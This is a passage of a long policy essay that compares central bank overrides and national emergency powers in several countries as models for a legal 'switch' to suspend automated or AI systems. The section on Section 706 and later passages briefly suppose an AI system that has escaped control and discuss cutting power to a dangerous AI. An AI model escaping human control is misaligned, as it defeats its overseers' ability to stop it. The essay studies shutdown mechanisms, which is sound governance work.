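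This argument supports the legislature's power to change the rules more clearly than one official's power to suspend them. Public opinion is not enough to justify the official's power either. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which half of US adults said AI development should pause, but a poll does not specify which system to stop or make anyone answerable for stopping it.

Another argument concerns people governed by a system they cannot question. The philosopher John Danaher calls rule by such systems algocracy. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that a public decision is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Algorithms that nobody can follow weaken both participation and understanding, so a system could lack legitimacy even if it made better decisions than officials would.

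Critics can reply that few citizens understand tax law or a central bank's forecasts either. It may be enough for most people that somebody they trust can examine the reasons. But a switch does not supply those reasons. If the mayor stops an obscure program without a clear motive, a builder understands no more than before.

Philip Pettit's theory of domination explains why good results are not enough. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree when somebody else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. A benefits claimant is in a similar position if officials can cut her payments through a program she cannot challenge. The people who control the program dominate her, since the program has no will of its own.

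The same reasoning applies to anyone who can switch the program off without restriction. Even if a mayor never abuses her switch, every builder still depends on her goodwill. Pettit's remedy is a right to contest decisions, which requires reasons that people can examine, a channel for objections and a forum that will hear them properly. This right is more useful to a claimant who has received one wrong decision than somebody else's power to stop the whole system.

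### The argument for tying officials' hands

Sometimes people automate a rule so that officials cannot bend it. Philosophers call this precommitment, and it works only if the people bound by the rule cannot release themselves. The standard example is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

An easy override can destroy the benefit before anybody uses it. Suppose a builder must spend $50,000 on plans and will make a profit of $20,000 if the permit program decides the application by its rules. If the mayor suspends the program to favour a rival, the builder loses the $50,000. Let *q* be the chance of that. The expected profit is

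20,000(1 − *q*) − 50,000*q* = 20,000 − 70,000*q*,

which is positive only if *q* is below about 29%. A builder who puts the chance at 30% will not draw up the plans, and an honest mayor cannot easily prove that the fear is mistaken.

Jon Elster, who made Odysseus the standard example of self-binding, later pointed out in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that constitutions often bind people who did not write them. Similarly, a council that bought the software ten years ago restricts a mayor elected by today's voters. The democratic argument therefore still has force, but it does not require a switch that is easy to use. The council can keep the power to change the rules by open vote, for all applicants and from a future date, while the mayor can suspend them only briefly and in an emergency.

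Central banks show how governments have tried to combine the two. A central bank sets interest rates, and a government seeking re-election may prefer low rates even if prices rise later. *Don't Take It for Granted* (Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl, 2025) describes how governments often pressed their central banks for low rates in the 1970s, when inflation passed 10% in many developed countries. Among 18 countries between 1970 and 1999, those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. This correlation doesn't prove that independence lowered inflation, since voters who dislike inflation may demand both an independent bank and careful budgets. The correlation largely disappears after 1999, when most of the countries already had highly independent banks and low inflation.

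Most such banks choose how to reach a goal but don't choose the goal. In Canada, for example, the government and the central bank agree on a 2% inflation target, and the bank sets interest rates to meet it. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom give ministers a legal power to override their central banks.

### Three central bank overrides

AustLII's *Differences of opinion with Government on questions of policy* sets out the procedure in section 11 of Australia's Reserve Bank Act for policy disputes between the government and the central bank. The treasurer (the finance minister) and the bank's board must first try to agree. If they fail, the board gives the treasurer a written statement of its position. The Governor-General, acting on ministers' advice, may then order the bank to adopt a policy. The treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for it. Each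 house of parliament must receive the order and both sides' statements within 15 sitting days.

No government has used this power. In 2023 an independent review recommended repealing it, partly because a government could threaten to use it. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Chapter 2* reports that the reviewers also said comparable countries had no such power, but the Canadian and British laws contradict them. The reviewers argued that parliament should hold the power instead of the executive. Macfarlane replied that parliament would rush through something worse in a crisis. Peter Costello, treasurer from 1996 to 2007, added that a hasty replacement might lack the duty to publish.

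Australia's Parliament kept the override, according to InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024). The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* repealed only the subsection of section 11 about keeping the government informed, and moved that duty to a new section.

Canada's government gained the power to override the central bank after a dispute that neither side had an agreed procedure for settling. In 1961, the government disliked the policy of James Coyne, the bank's governor, and introduced a bill declaring his post vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill and the Senate rejected it, but Coyne resigned. His successor accepted the job on condition that the law made clear who had the final say over monetary policy, and parliament added the override power in 1967.

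Under section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), the finance minister must consult the governor and obtain the cabinet's approval before issuing a directive to the central bank. The directive must be in writing, in specific terms and for a specified period. The government must publish it at once and put it before parliament within 15 days. Kronick and colleagues say the government must also publish its rationale, but section 14 mentions only the directive.

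No minister has issued a directive, according to the R Street Institute's *Central Bank Independence*. A 1992 official report recommended keeping the power, on the understanding that the governor would resign if a minister used it. Kronick and colleagues want the minister to bring a motion before parliament first, so that the opposition can question the directive and financial markets can react. As of June 2026, the Act did not require this.

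Britain has several overrides with very different safeguards. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (Salib and Skinner, 2020) traces the oldest to 1946. It lets the Treasury, the finance ministry, direct the Bank of England after consulting the governor, whenever the Treasury thinks this "necessary in the public interest". The law does not require the Treasury to tell parliament or the public.

In 1998, parliament removed interest rates from that power and created a narrower one in *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998) of the Bank of England Act. The Treasury must be satisfied that "extreme economic circumstances" require a direction, which it gives by order. The order takes effect at once but lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it, and after three months in any case. The 28-day count pauses while either house is adjourned for more than four days, so an order made at the start of a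 six-week recess could last about ten weeks without a vote.

The Treasury can also direct the Bank, in its role as a financial regulator, to comply with the country's international obligations. Parliament added a fourth power in 2012, after the financial crisis. One of its two triggers depends on the Bank notifying the Treasury that public money is at risk. Some people suspected the Bank of delaying such notices, which is a reason not to let a body control the trigger for orders it may receive. By 2020, the Treasury had used none of these powers.

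### Whether publicity keeps an override rare

Macfarlane attributes Australia's record to the duty to publish both sides' reasons, which makes an override politically damaging. The economist Susanne Lohmann's model of central banking, as Salib and Skinner summarise it, shows how this damage can help. The government overrides the bank only when it gains more than it loses politically. Suppose a government gains 20 points from a rate cut before an election and 100 from a rescue in a severe crisis. If it loses 5 points by overriding the bank, it will do so in both cases. If it loses 50, it will do so only in the crisis, and if it loses 150, it will never do so, even when it should.

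The British power of 1946 carries no legal duty to publish, so it is the best available test of whether that duty explains why such powers go unused. To Salib and Skinner's knowledge, nobody has used this one either, so compulsory publicity cannot be the whole explanation. During the crisis of 2007–2008, the finance minister Alistair Darling asked whether he could use the power to direct the Bank's emergency lending. Officials advised that this might be legal, but he feared that "a public row" with the governor would be disastrous. He expected the dispute to become public whether or not the law required it, and this fear could have deterred a justified override as easily as an unjustified one.

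It is also hard to judge an override power's influence from the fact that it has never been used. Before 1998, the British finance minister had the final say over interest rates, backed by a power that no minister ever formally used. Australian governments have sometimes considered an override, and each time one side backed down or the two compromised, according to Desi Australia (2025). The public may never learn of a concession that a central bank makes to avoid an order.

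Having to publish an override deters a minister from abusing the power only if the minister expects the public to disapprove. In 2024, the Greens, a small Australian party, called on the treasurer to use the override to force interest rates down.

Politicians can put pressure on a central bank even when they have no formal power to override it. US law gives the president no override over interest rates, yet Salib and Skinner describe informal pressure under Presidents Johnson, Nixon and Trump. They suggest that a narrow written power might protect a central bank better than none. A narrow power can also protect ministers from demands to intervene. Members of parliament pressed ministers to use the broad 1946 power for all sorts of purposes, including getting the Queen's portrait onto banknotes before her coronation in 1953, but pressed much less for use of the narrower powers.

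The evidence supports a modest version of the publicity claim. A visible and politically risky override can remain in law for decades without routine use, and a duty to publish adds to the risk. No override has been formally used in any of the three countries, so nobody can measure how much risk the duty adds.

### What a designer can copy

The city could copy Australia by publishing both the mayor's reasons and a statement from the staff who run the permit program. Residents could then compare her claim that the flood map is wrong with the staff's own tests. A software fault may not allow time for consultation, as central bank disputes usually do, so the mayor should be able to stop the program first and publish within a day. The city should also publish any request from her office to change how the program decides, so that residents can see pressure that never leads to an order.

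Some details may have to wait, for example if they would show an attacker how to exploit a fault. Canadian law allows a similar delay when the Bank of Canada uses certain powers to buy assets in a market crisis. The Bank can hold back the public notice until the governor thinks publishing it will not make the crisis materially worse. The city should let somebody other than the mayor approve any delay, and set a final date for publication.

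The order should name both the person who gave it and their office. Australia requires the government to accept responsibility for the policy, which prevents a treasurer from presenting it as the bank's own choice. A mayor who orders a software supplier to suspend the program should likewise sign the order, so that she cannot later call the stop a technical decision.

The central bank laws are less useful on the right to contest a suspension. Under the British test, the Treasury must be "satisfied" that the circumstances are extreme, and Salib and Skinner expect courts to be reluctant to overrule its judgement. Builders need a stronger test that lets a judge decide whether the evidence supported the suspension and lift it if it did not. Residents of the streets that flood need the same access to a judge when the mayor refuses to stop the program, and she should have to give them her reasons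 in writing.

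## How Western constitutions grant and limit emergency powers

Emergency powers can set aside ordinary law across a whole country, whereas a central bank override changes one policy of one institution. The people who draft emergency powers have therefore had to specify more exactly who declares an emergency, who confirms it, what the government may then do, what it may never set aside, and how the power ends.

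In a crisis, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator. One of the two consuls who headed the state named him, usually at the Senate's request, for a particular task such as fighting a war. Each consul could block the other, but nobody shared the dictator's command. Custom required him to resign when he finished the task, or after six months at the latest. Nobody could vote him out sooner, so Rome relied on the short term and on the custom that the consul named someone other than himself.

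Modern texts involve more people.

| Power | Who declares | Who must confirm | When it lapses | Renewal | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | A consul | Nobody in practice | After 6 months | None by custom | The dictator, by resigning |
| France, Article 16 | The president | Nobody | No fixed date | Not needed | The president |
| Germany, state of defence | The Bundestag (lower house), by two-thirds of votes cast and a majority of all members | The Bundesrat (the states' chamber) | No fixed date | Not needed | The Bundestag with the Bundesrat's consent |
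| UK, Civil Contingencies Act | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would take too long | Both houses, within 7 days of receiving the regulations | After 30 days | New regulations for up to 30 days, with the same votes | Both houses |
| Canada, Emergencies Act | The cabinet | Both houses, on a motion presented within 7 sitting days | After 30, 60, 90 or 120 days, depending on the type | Any number of times, with the same votes | The cabinet or either house |
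| US, National Emergencies Act | The president | Nobody | After 1 year | A notice from the president | The president, or Congress by passing a law |
| US, section 706, radio | The president | Nobody | No fixed date | Not needed | The president |
| US, section 706, wire | The president | Nobody | 6 months after the war or threat of war ends | Not needed | The president, or Congress by a resolution of doubtful validity |

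### Declaring and confirming an emergency

France gives its president the most freedom. Article 16, as translated in the Constitute Project's *France 1958 (rev. 2008)*, applies only when there is a serious and immediate threat to the country's institutions, independence, territory or international commitments, and the constitutional authorities have stopped working properly. The president must consult the prime minister, the heads of both houses of parliament and the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws, but need not take their advice. Unlike most presidential acts, invoking Article 16 does not require the prime minister's signature.

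Under Germany's constitution, the Basic Law (English text on Legislationline), the government must ask parliament to declare a state of defence, which requires a two-thirds majority, so the chancellor cannot declare one alone. If the Bundestag cannot meet in time, a Joint Committee of members from both chambers decides by the same majority. If an armed attack has begun and no federal authority can decide at once, the state of defence counts as declared from the moment the attack started. This last rule works like an automatic trigger because it depends on events and needs no vote.

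British and Canadian ministers act first and face a vote soon afterwards. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) describes the British conditions as a "triple lock". An emergency must have occurred or be about to occur, the measures must be necessary and urgent, and they must be appropriate and proportionate. Ministers only have to be "satisfied" that these conditions are met, which is the same loose test as in British central bank law.

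Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) gives judges more to test. The cabinet must believe "on reasonable grounds" that an emergency exists, and the emergency must be one that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The government must then put its reasons and a motion for confirmation to both houses of Parliament, and if either house rejects the motion, the emergency ends that day. The act does not limit how long the houses may debate, and the emergency stays in force until the vote.

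In the United States, the president can declare a national emergency without anyone's confirmation. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires the president to publish the declaration and send it to Congress immediately, but does not define an emergency (text from GovInfo). A companion law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), is narrower. Under it, the president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president must also consult Congress "in every possible instance", but does not need its agreement (*International Emergency Economic Powers*, text from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office).

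### What the powers reach and what they leave alone

British emergency regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament can, including suspending other laws and confiscating property without compensation. An emergency can include serious damage to human welfare from disruption to communications or to supplies of money or energy, so a fault in an AI system that routes bank payments could qualify.

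Britain's emergency regulations may not conscript anyone, ban strikes, change criminal procedure or create offences that carry more than three months in prison. Nor may they amend the Human Rights Act or the legislation that grants the emergency powers. Canada also bars emergency orders from altering its Emergencies Act, and Germany's Joint Committee cannot amend or suspend the constitution. Without such rules, a government could use an emergency order to remove the time limit on later ones.

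In Canada, emergency powers and their time limits depend on the type of emergency. A public order emergency, in which the government is most likely to be acting against its own critics, has the shortest limit, 30 days. During one, the cabinet can ban certain assemblies, restrict the use of specified property and take control of public utilities. In an international emergency, which lasts 60 days, the government can control any specified industry or service, including its equipment, but may not use that power to censor or control information. A public welfare emergency, such as a flood or an epidemic, lasts 90 days. In a war emergency, which lasts 120 days, the cabinet can make almost any order it reasonably believes necessary or advisable, but it cannot conscript people.

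French and German drafters took particular care to protect the institutions that can object. France's Article 16 limits the president's measures mainly by their purpose, which must be to get the constitutional authorities working again as soon as possible. But parliament has the right to sit throughout, and the president cannot dissolve the National Assembly. During a state of defence in Germany, the chancellor takes command of the armed forces, and a new law can let the authorities hold people for up to four days if no judge has been able to act sooner. But nobody may impair the work of the Constitutional Court or dissolve the Bundestag. If the Bundestag's term would run out during this period, it continues until six months after the state of defence ends.

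In the United States, declaring a national emergency activates powers that Congress has placed in other laws, but confers none of its own. One of these laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), lets the president block almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Wilful violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and people who comply in good faith are immune from lawsuits over their compliance.

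IEEPA exempts personal messages that transfer nothing of value and most "informational materials", such as films and publications. An AI company could argue that this exemption covers a chatbot's answers. The government could reply that it does not cover some material that export control law already restricts. Congress wrote the exemption with compact discs and news wires in mind, so neither side could rely on the wording alone.

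### Ending an emergency

The most important difference between these laws is who can keep an emergency in force. British and Canadian emergencies lapse unless parliament votes to continue them. In the United States, the president alone can continue an emergency by publishing a notice during the 90 days before its anniversary. Without that notice, it lapses on the anniversary.

Congress can end a US national emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto, and Congress changed the act in 1985.

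The act also requires each house to meet every six months "to consider a vote" on ending the emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, the houses appear to have read this as allowing a fast vote if a member proposes one. The fast procedure gives a committee 15 days to report and the full house three more days to vote, but either house can vote to change that timetable.

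Canadian legislators can more easily force a vote on ending an emergency. If 20 members of the House of Commons or 10 senators sign a motion to end one, their house must take it up within three sitting days and vote after at most ten hours of debate. Before each renewal, the cabinet must review every order still in force and revoke those it no longer needs.

Renewals are a weakness in both countries, because a government with a parliamentary majority can expect to win every vote. A member of the committee examining the British bill wanted the government to seek a full Act of Parliament after the first period. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2003) records the argument that repeated extensions would be constitutional but "far less satisfactory". The final act nevertheless lets ministers replace lapsed regulations as often as parliament approves new ones.

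Germany's constitution makes a state of defence easier to end than to declare. Declaring one takes two-thirds of the votes in the Bundestag, but ending it takes an ordinary majority and the Bundesrat's consent. The two chambers must end it without delay once the conditions for it no longer exist. Any laws the Joint Committee has passed lapse within six months after the state of defence ends.

Article 16 of the French constitution sets no end date for the president's emergency powers. After 30 days, the head of either house of parliament, 60 deputies or 60 senators can ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions for using them still apply. After 60 days the Council reviews the question without being asked, and it can do so again at any time. It gives its answer as a public opinion (*avis* in the French text), and Article 16 does not oblige the president to stop using the powers if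 the opinion is unfavourable.

### Reviewing what the government did

Canada has the most thorough review. A committee with members from all the larger parties, sworn to secrecy, examines how the government uses its emergency powers and reports at least every 60 days. If the government keeps an order out of the official gazette, the committee receives it within two days and can revoke it within the next 30, so the government cannot avoid control by keeping orders secret.

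Within 60 days after the emergency ends, the government must set up an inquiry into why it declared the emergency and what it did. The report must reach parliament within 360 days after the emergency ends. People who suffered loss because of the emergency measures can claim reasonable compensation and appeal to a federal judge if they think the offer is too low. In return, they must give up their right to sue the government. The same approach would suit a city whose mayor suspends the permit program, since a builder who lost money could be paid without proving that the mayor acted corruptly.

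American law relies mainly on the president's own reports. Under the rules that GovInfo reproduces, the president must send Congress all significant emergency orders and an account of the spending for every six months of the emergency. IEEPA adds a report on the reasons for using its powers and further reports every six months. Congress can hold hearings on any of this, but neither law requires somebody outside the executive to investigate. The British act does not require an inquiry either. By July 2026 nobody had used its emergency powers, so they had produced nothing to inquire into. (The section "How emergency powers have been used and abused" covers practice in all these countries.)

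### Section 706, an existing switch for communications

In the United States, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, reproduced by GovInfo, already lets the president close communications networks, though it treats radio and wire differently.

The president can close any radio station, have its equipment removed or let a government department use it after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or some "other national emergency", or to preserve the country's neutrality. This power has no time limit. The president's power over wire communications requires a war or threat of war involving the United States. It ends six months after the war or threat does, or earlier if Congress says so by concurrent resolution. Congress never replaced the resolution clause after the *Chadha* ruling, so the president could probably ignore such a resolution.

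Under Section 706, owners are entitled to compensation if the government uses or controls their equipment, but the section does not mention compensation for closing it. An owner who rejects the president's figure receives 75% of it and can sue for more. Unless a company meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, the maximum fine under the section itself for disobeying an order is $5,000, far less than a large AI company would lose by closing for an hour.

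JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) objects that the president can use these powers without asking Congress. Matthew Conaty's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, focuses on a clause that lets the president give some messages priority during a war. The section does not define "war", and cyberattacks make it harder to say when one has begun. The precedents also favour the president. In a 1919 case about the wartime seizure of telephone lines, the Supreme Court held that a claim of abused discretion was "beyond the reach of judicial power".

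Conaty would define war by reference to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on military action without a declaration of war. He would add a ban on interfering with free speech and a fast route to an appeals court.

Scholars have debated whether section 706 amounts to an internet kill switch. It has two defects as a switch for AI. First, data centres communicate mainly by cable, so unless war threatened, the president would have to stretch the wire clause to cover an AI system that had escaped control. Second, closing a cable link, like any network cut, would contain the system but leave it running.

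### Schmitt and Rossiter on who decides

All these texts assume that rules written in advance can govern an emergency. The German jurist Carl Schmitt denied this in *Political Theology* (1922), which opens with "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that laws suit normal conditions, and that nobody can list every emergency beforehand or say what each will require. Somebody must therefore decide whether an emergency exists and what to do about it. In his view, a constitution can at most name that person, and whoever can suspend the law holds the supreme power in the state. Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933 and defended Hitler's rule.

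Schmitt's premise is hard to dispute, especially for new technology. A statute from 2020 could not have described the Hugging Face incident. But it does not follow that one person must make the whole decision. In Canada the cabinet declares an emergency, either house of parliament can end it, and a judge can review whether the grounds were reasonable. Schmitt could reply that in a severe enough crisis somebody must still decide whether parliament can meet at all. The German rule for a sudden attack only partly solves this problem, because officials have to recognise an attack before they can act on it.

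In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter accepted that democracies sometimes need something close to a dictatorship, and asked how they could survive it. He took Rome as his model and set out eleven conditions. His conditions included granting emergency power only when the state's survival depends on it, and providing at the start for that power to end. The measures should go no further than is necessary to meet the crisis and have no permanent effects. The people in charge should represent everyone who wants to defend the constitution, and should have to answer for what they did. After the crisis, ordinary government should return as completely as possible.

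Two of Rossiter's conditions are especially useful for judging a switch. The person who receives the power should not decide when it begins or when it ends. Germany meets both conditions because parliament makes both decisions. Rome met the first but let the dictator decide whether to give up the power early. The French and American presidents can declare emergencies that increase their own powers, and can normally keep them in force. The mayor in the earlier example has similar control if the charter also lets her choose when to switch the permit program back on.

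### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to prevent endless renewals of emergency powers. The executive could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature could meet. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Ackerman also wanted the opposition to hold a majority on the oversight committees, so that members whose votes the government would need could see its evidence.

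Suppose a minister orders banks to suspend an AI system that routes payments, because it has sent money to the wrong accounts. Parliament has one house with 300 members, who all vote, and the government holds 165 seats. The first period lasts 14 days, and each extension lasts 60.

| Vote | Day | Share needed | Votes needed | Opposition votes needed | Votes that can end the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
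| First | 14 | More than half | 151 | 0 | 150 |
| Second | 74 | 60% | 180 | 15 | 121 |
| Third | 134 | 70% | 210 | 45 | 91 |
| Fourth and later | 194 and every 60 days after | 80% | 240 | 75 | 61 |

The government can win the first vote by itself. By day 74 it has to persuade 15 opponents, and by day 194 more than half of them. If the minister stopped the system to help a rival company, the opposition can let the order lapse on day 74 by withholding its votes. If every renewal needed only a simple majority, as in Canada, the government could keep the order in force for as long as its own members agreed. Under the American rules, ending the order against a president's veto would take two-thirds of the votes, or 200 of the 300, and two-thirds of any second house.

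Ackerman's scheme does less to limit a stop during its first 74 days, which may be long enough to bankrupt the company that built the system. It also increases the risk of a missed stop. If the system would still send money to the wrong accounts on day 194, 61 members can put it back into service anyway, perhaps because its developer employs many people in their districts. Requiring larger majorities over time suits an emergency that should fade, but a software fault may last until somebody repairs it.

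One remedy, which the British committee member wanted, is for parliament to pass an ordinary law that sets safety rules for all payment systems while the order is in force. This takes only 151 votes, and the company can then return to business by meeting the rules. But the same 151 members could also pass a law aimed at this company alone, or repeal the requirement for rising majorities. Unless the constitution protects the scheme, therefore, it does not bind a determined majority.

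### Acting outside the law

Oren Gross, another legal scholar, worried that emergency laws gradually become normal. Each use creates a precedent, and officials start to apply powers meant for a crisis to ordinary problems. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposed that officials who believe a disaster requires them to break the law should do so, admit it and submit to the public's judgement. The public can approve, for example through a law that protects the official from liability, a pardon, a jury's acquittal or re-election. If it refuses, the official faces prosecution or dismissal.

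Gross thought this uncertainty was useful, because officials would break the law only when the danger seemed worth the personal risk. His model applies to a gap that Colgan and colleagues found in American law, where no official can cut the electricity to a dangerous AI system quickly and lawfully. Under it, a governor could order the cut anyway, announce it the same day and ask the legislature for protection.

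The order would still depend on an engineer at the electricity company, who would have to decide within minutes whether to join in an illegal act without the immunity that IEEPA gives to people who comply. Many would reasonably refuse. Later approval may also depend more on the governor's popularity than on the danger. A legislature controlled by the governor's party can forgive a wrongful stop as easily as a justified one, and the company bears the loss unless the legislature also votes to compensate it.

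Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that law restrains the executive much in a crisis. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that legislatures and courts lack the executive's information, act more slowly and fear blame for obstructing it. Congress therefore passes vague laws that hand over power, and judges defer to the officials who use them. They think politics restrains a president instead, through elections, public opinion and the need to seem trustworthy. To convince people that an emergency is real, a president may accept limits voluntarily, for example by giving members of the other party a role or letting an independent body check the evidence.

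The 1919 telephone case and the president's annual renewals fit this argument. It is less reassuring for someone the public dislikes or has never heard of, such as the foreign owner of a small AI company. Political restraint also depends partly on law, because opponents can learn of an order when the government has to publish it, and a deadline gives them a set time to oppose it. The rules for ending an emergency determine how much support they need. In Canada they need a majority in only one house, while in the United States they need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Public anger that would end an emergency in Canada might therefore not be enough to end one in the United States.

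## How emergency powers have been used and abused

Posner and Vermeule's doubts about the law are partly about history. Germany, the United States, France and Canada have each used emergency powers in ways that tested the safeguards.

### Article 48 in Weimar Germany

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution allowed the president to take the measures necessary to restore public security and order, including using the army and suspending seven basic rights. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign each order, and the elected parliament, the Reichstag, could cancel it by a simple majority.

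Friedrich Ebert, the first president of the Weimar Republic, used Article 48 more than 130 times, at first mainly to suppress uprisings and later to deal with the collapse of the currency. Historians often credit some of these orders with helping the republic survive.

The Reichstag's power to cancel emergency decrees failed to restrain the president in July 1930. After the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget plans, President Paul von Hindenburg enacted them by decree. When the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued a new version of the decree. The Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107 in the election that followed. The Social Democrats then tolerated Brüning's decrees, partly because they feared the result of another election. In 1932, the president issued 66 emergency decrees, while the Reichstag passed five laws. Germany's present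 constitution forbids dissolving the Bundestag during a state of defence because the president had been able to dissolve the body that was supposed to restrain him.

Germany's constitutional court also did little to limit the use of emergency powers. In July 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to remove the government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. Three months later, the court ruled that he could take over the administration temporarily but could not depose the ministers, yet his officials kept control after the ruling.

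On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire in the Reichstag building, Hindenburg suspended all seven rights at Hitler's request. The police arrested thousands of people, including Communist members of the Reichstag. In March, with the Communists excluded, the Reichstag gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws by itself. This Enabling Act required a two-thirds majority and was due to lapse after four years, but by then only Nazis and their guests sat in the Reichstag, and they renewed it. Ackerman's rising majorities would fail in the same way if the government could arrest its opponents before the vote.

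Article 48 was only one cause of the Weimar Republic's collapse. From July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats in the Reichstag, so parties that supported democracy could no longer form a majority.

### American emergencies that do not end

In 1973, a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including one President Roosevelt had declared during the bank failures of 1933, as the writer Becky Little recounts. The committee also found more than 470 emergency powers in federal law, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025). Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

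Presidents have routinely renewed emergencies before the act's yearly deadline. Fifty-one national emergencies were in force after the newest declaration, on 26 August 2026. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian militants were holding American diplomats hostage. Every president since has renewed it, although the hostages came home in January 1981. In September 2026, President Trump issued the 25th consecutive yearly renewal of an emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

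Most of the 51 emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals. A president who lets one lapse risks lifting the sanctions by default, but can renew it with just a notice. A yearly deadline is a weak safeguard when the person who benefits from the power can extend it so easily.

The *Chadha* ruling of 1983 weakened the other safeguard, Congress's power to end an emergency by simple majorities. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. The House of Representatives voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, which would have been enough before *Chadha*. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 short of two-thirds.

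Congress has ended only one emergency under the National Emergencies Act, the COVID-19 emergency, through a resolution that President Biden signed in April 2023. In February 2026, the House passed *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* (2026), a resolution to end the emergency used to justify tariffs on Canadian goods. That emergency was still in force in August.

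For decades, U.S. presidents used emergency powers less than the law allowed. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts only five emergency declarations before 2019 that did not rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. All five followed sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. Between 1981 and January 2025, presidents declared about seven emergencies of all kinds per four-year term, according to The Spokesman-Review (2025). Trump declared 12 in the first 20 months of his second term.

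Presidents of both US parties have stretched these powers. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* criticises Biden for using the COVID-19 emergency to justify a student loan forgiveness plan worth more than $400 billion, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2023. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) examines the energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office, supposedly because the country produced too little energy. Federal agencies used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration tried to block new wind farms. Diamond works for an environmental law centre, but the attempt to block wind farms is hard to explain if the shortage was the real reason for the emergency.

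Diamond points out that a president needs only to declare an emergency to use nearly 100 emergency powers. Courts often treat the declaration as a political question that they should not decide, which leaves them no standard to apply. Diamond wants judges to examine the government's evidence more closely when its stated reasons look like a pretext.

Congress could also reverse the default by passing the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. Its supporters were still working on the text in June 2026, and *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) was still calling for reform that November.

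### The 2026 tariff ruling

Courts have been more willing to decide what a president may do during an emergency than whether one exists. *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (Hickey, 2026) reports that in 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs. The government relied on the law's power to "regulate" imports, but on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this power does not include tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026).

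The ruling left the emergencies themselves in force. At an earlier hearing, a government lawyer had argued that IEEPA allowed tariffs only against an urgent threat, but that no court could review whether the threat was real. According to The Preamble, one of the judges asked, "If they're not reviewable, how are they limits?"

Judicial review worked in this case, but it took about a year. By then the government had collected more than $130 billion in tariffs, and it imposed replacements within hours of the ruling, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The ruling moved the president from a power with no effective end date to section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which caps tariffs at 15% and requires Congress's consent after 150 days.

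The decision would help an AI company less in challenging a stop order. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, but it expressly lets the president block and prohibit transactions involving foreign interests. The company would probably have to argue that the order fell under one of the law's exceptions or that the threat was not real, and judges have been reluctant to decide whether a threat is real.

### France after 2015

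France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris terrorist attacks of 13 November 2015. It used a 1955 statute, not Article 16 of the constitution, so the government needed parliament's approval to extend the emergency beyond 12 days. The National Assembly approved the extension by 551 votes to 6.

The emergency law let officials search homes and confine people to a particular place without a judge's approval. Police carried out more than 4,000 such searches. Officials also used the powers for purposes other than counterterrorism. Shortly before the Paris climate conference, they placed 24 environmental activists under house arrest. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the house arrests, reasoning that the police were too busy with the terrorist threat to also deal with disorder at the conference. Amnesty International's *A Right Not a Threat* (2017)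 counted 639 orders barring individuals from protests, 574 of them against people demonstrating against labour law changes.

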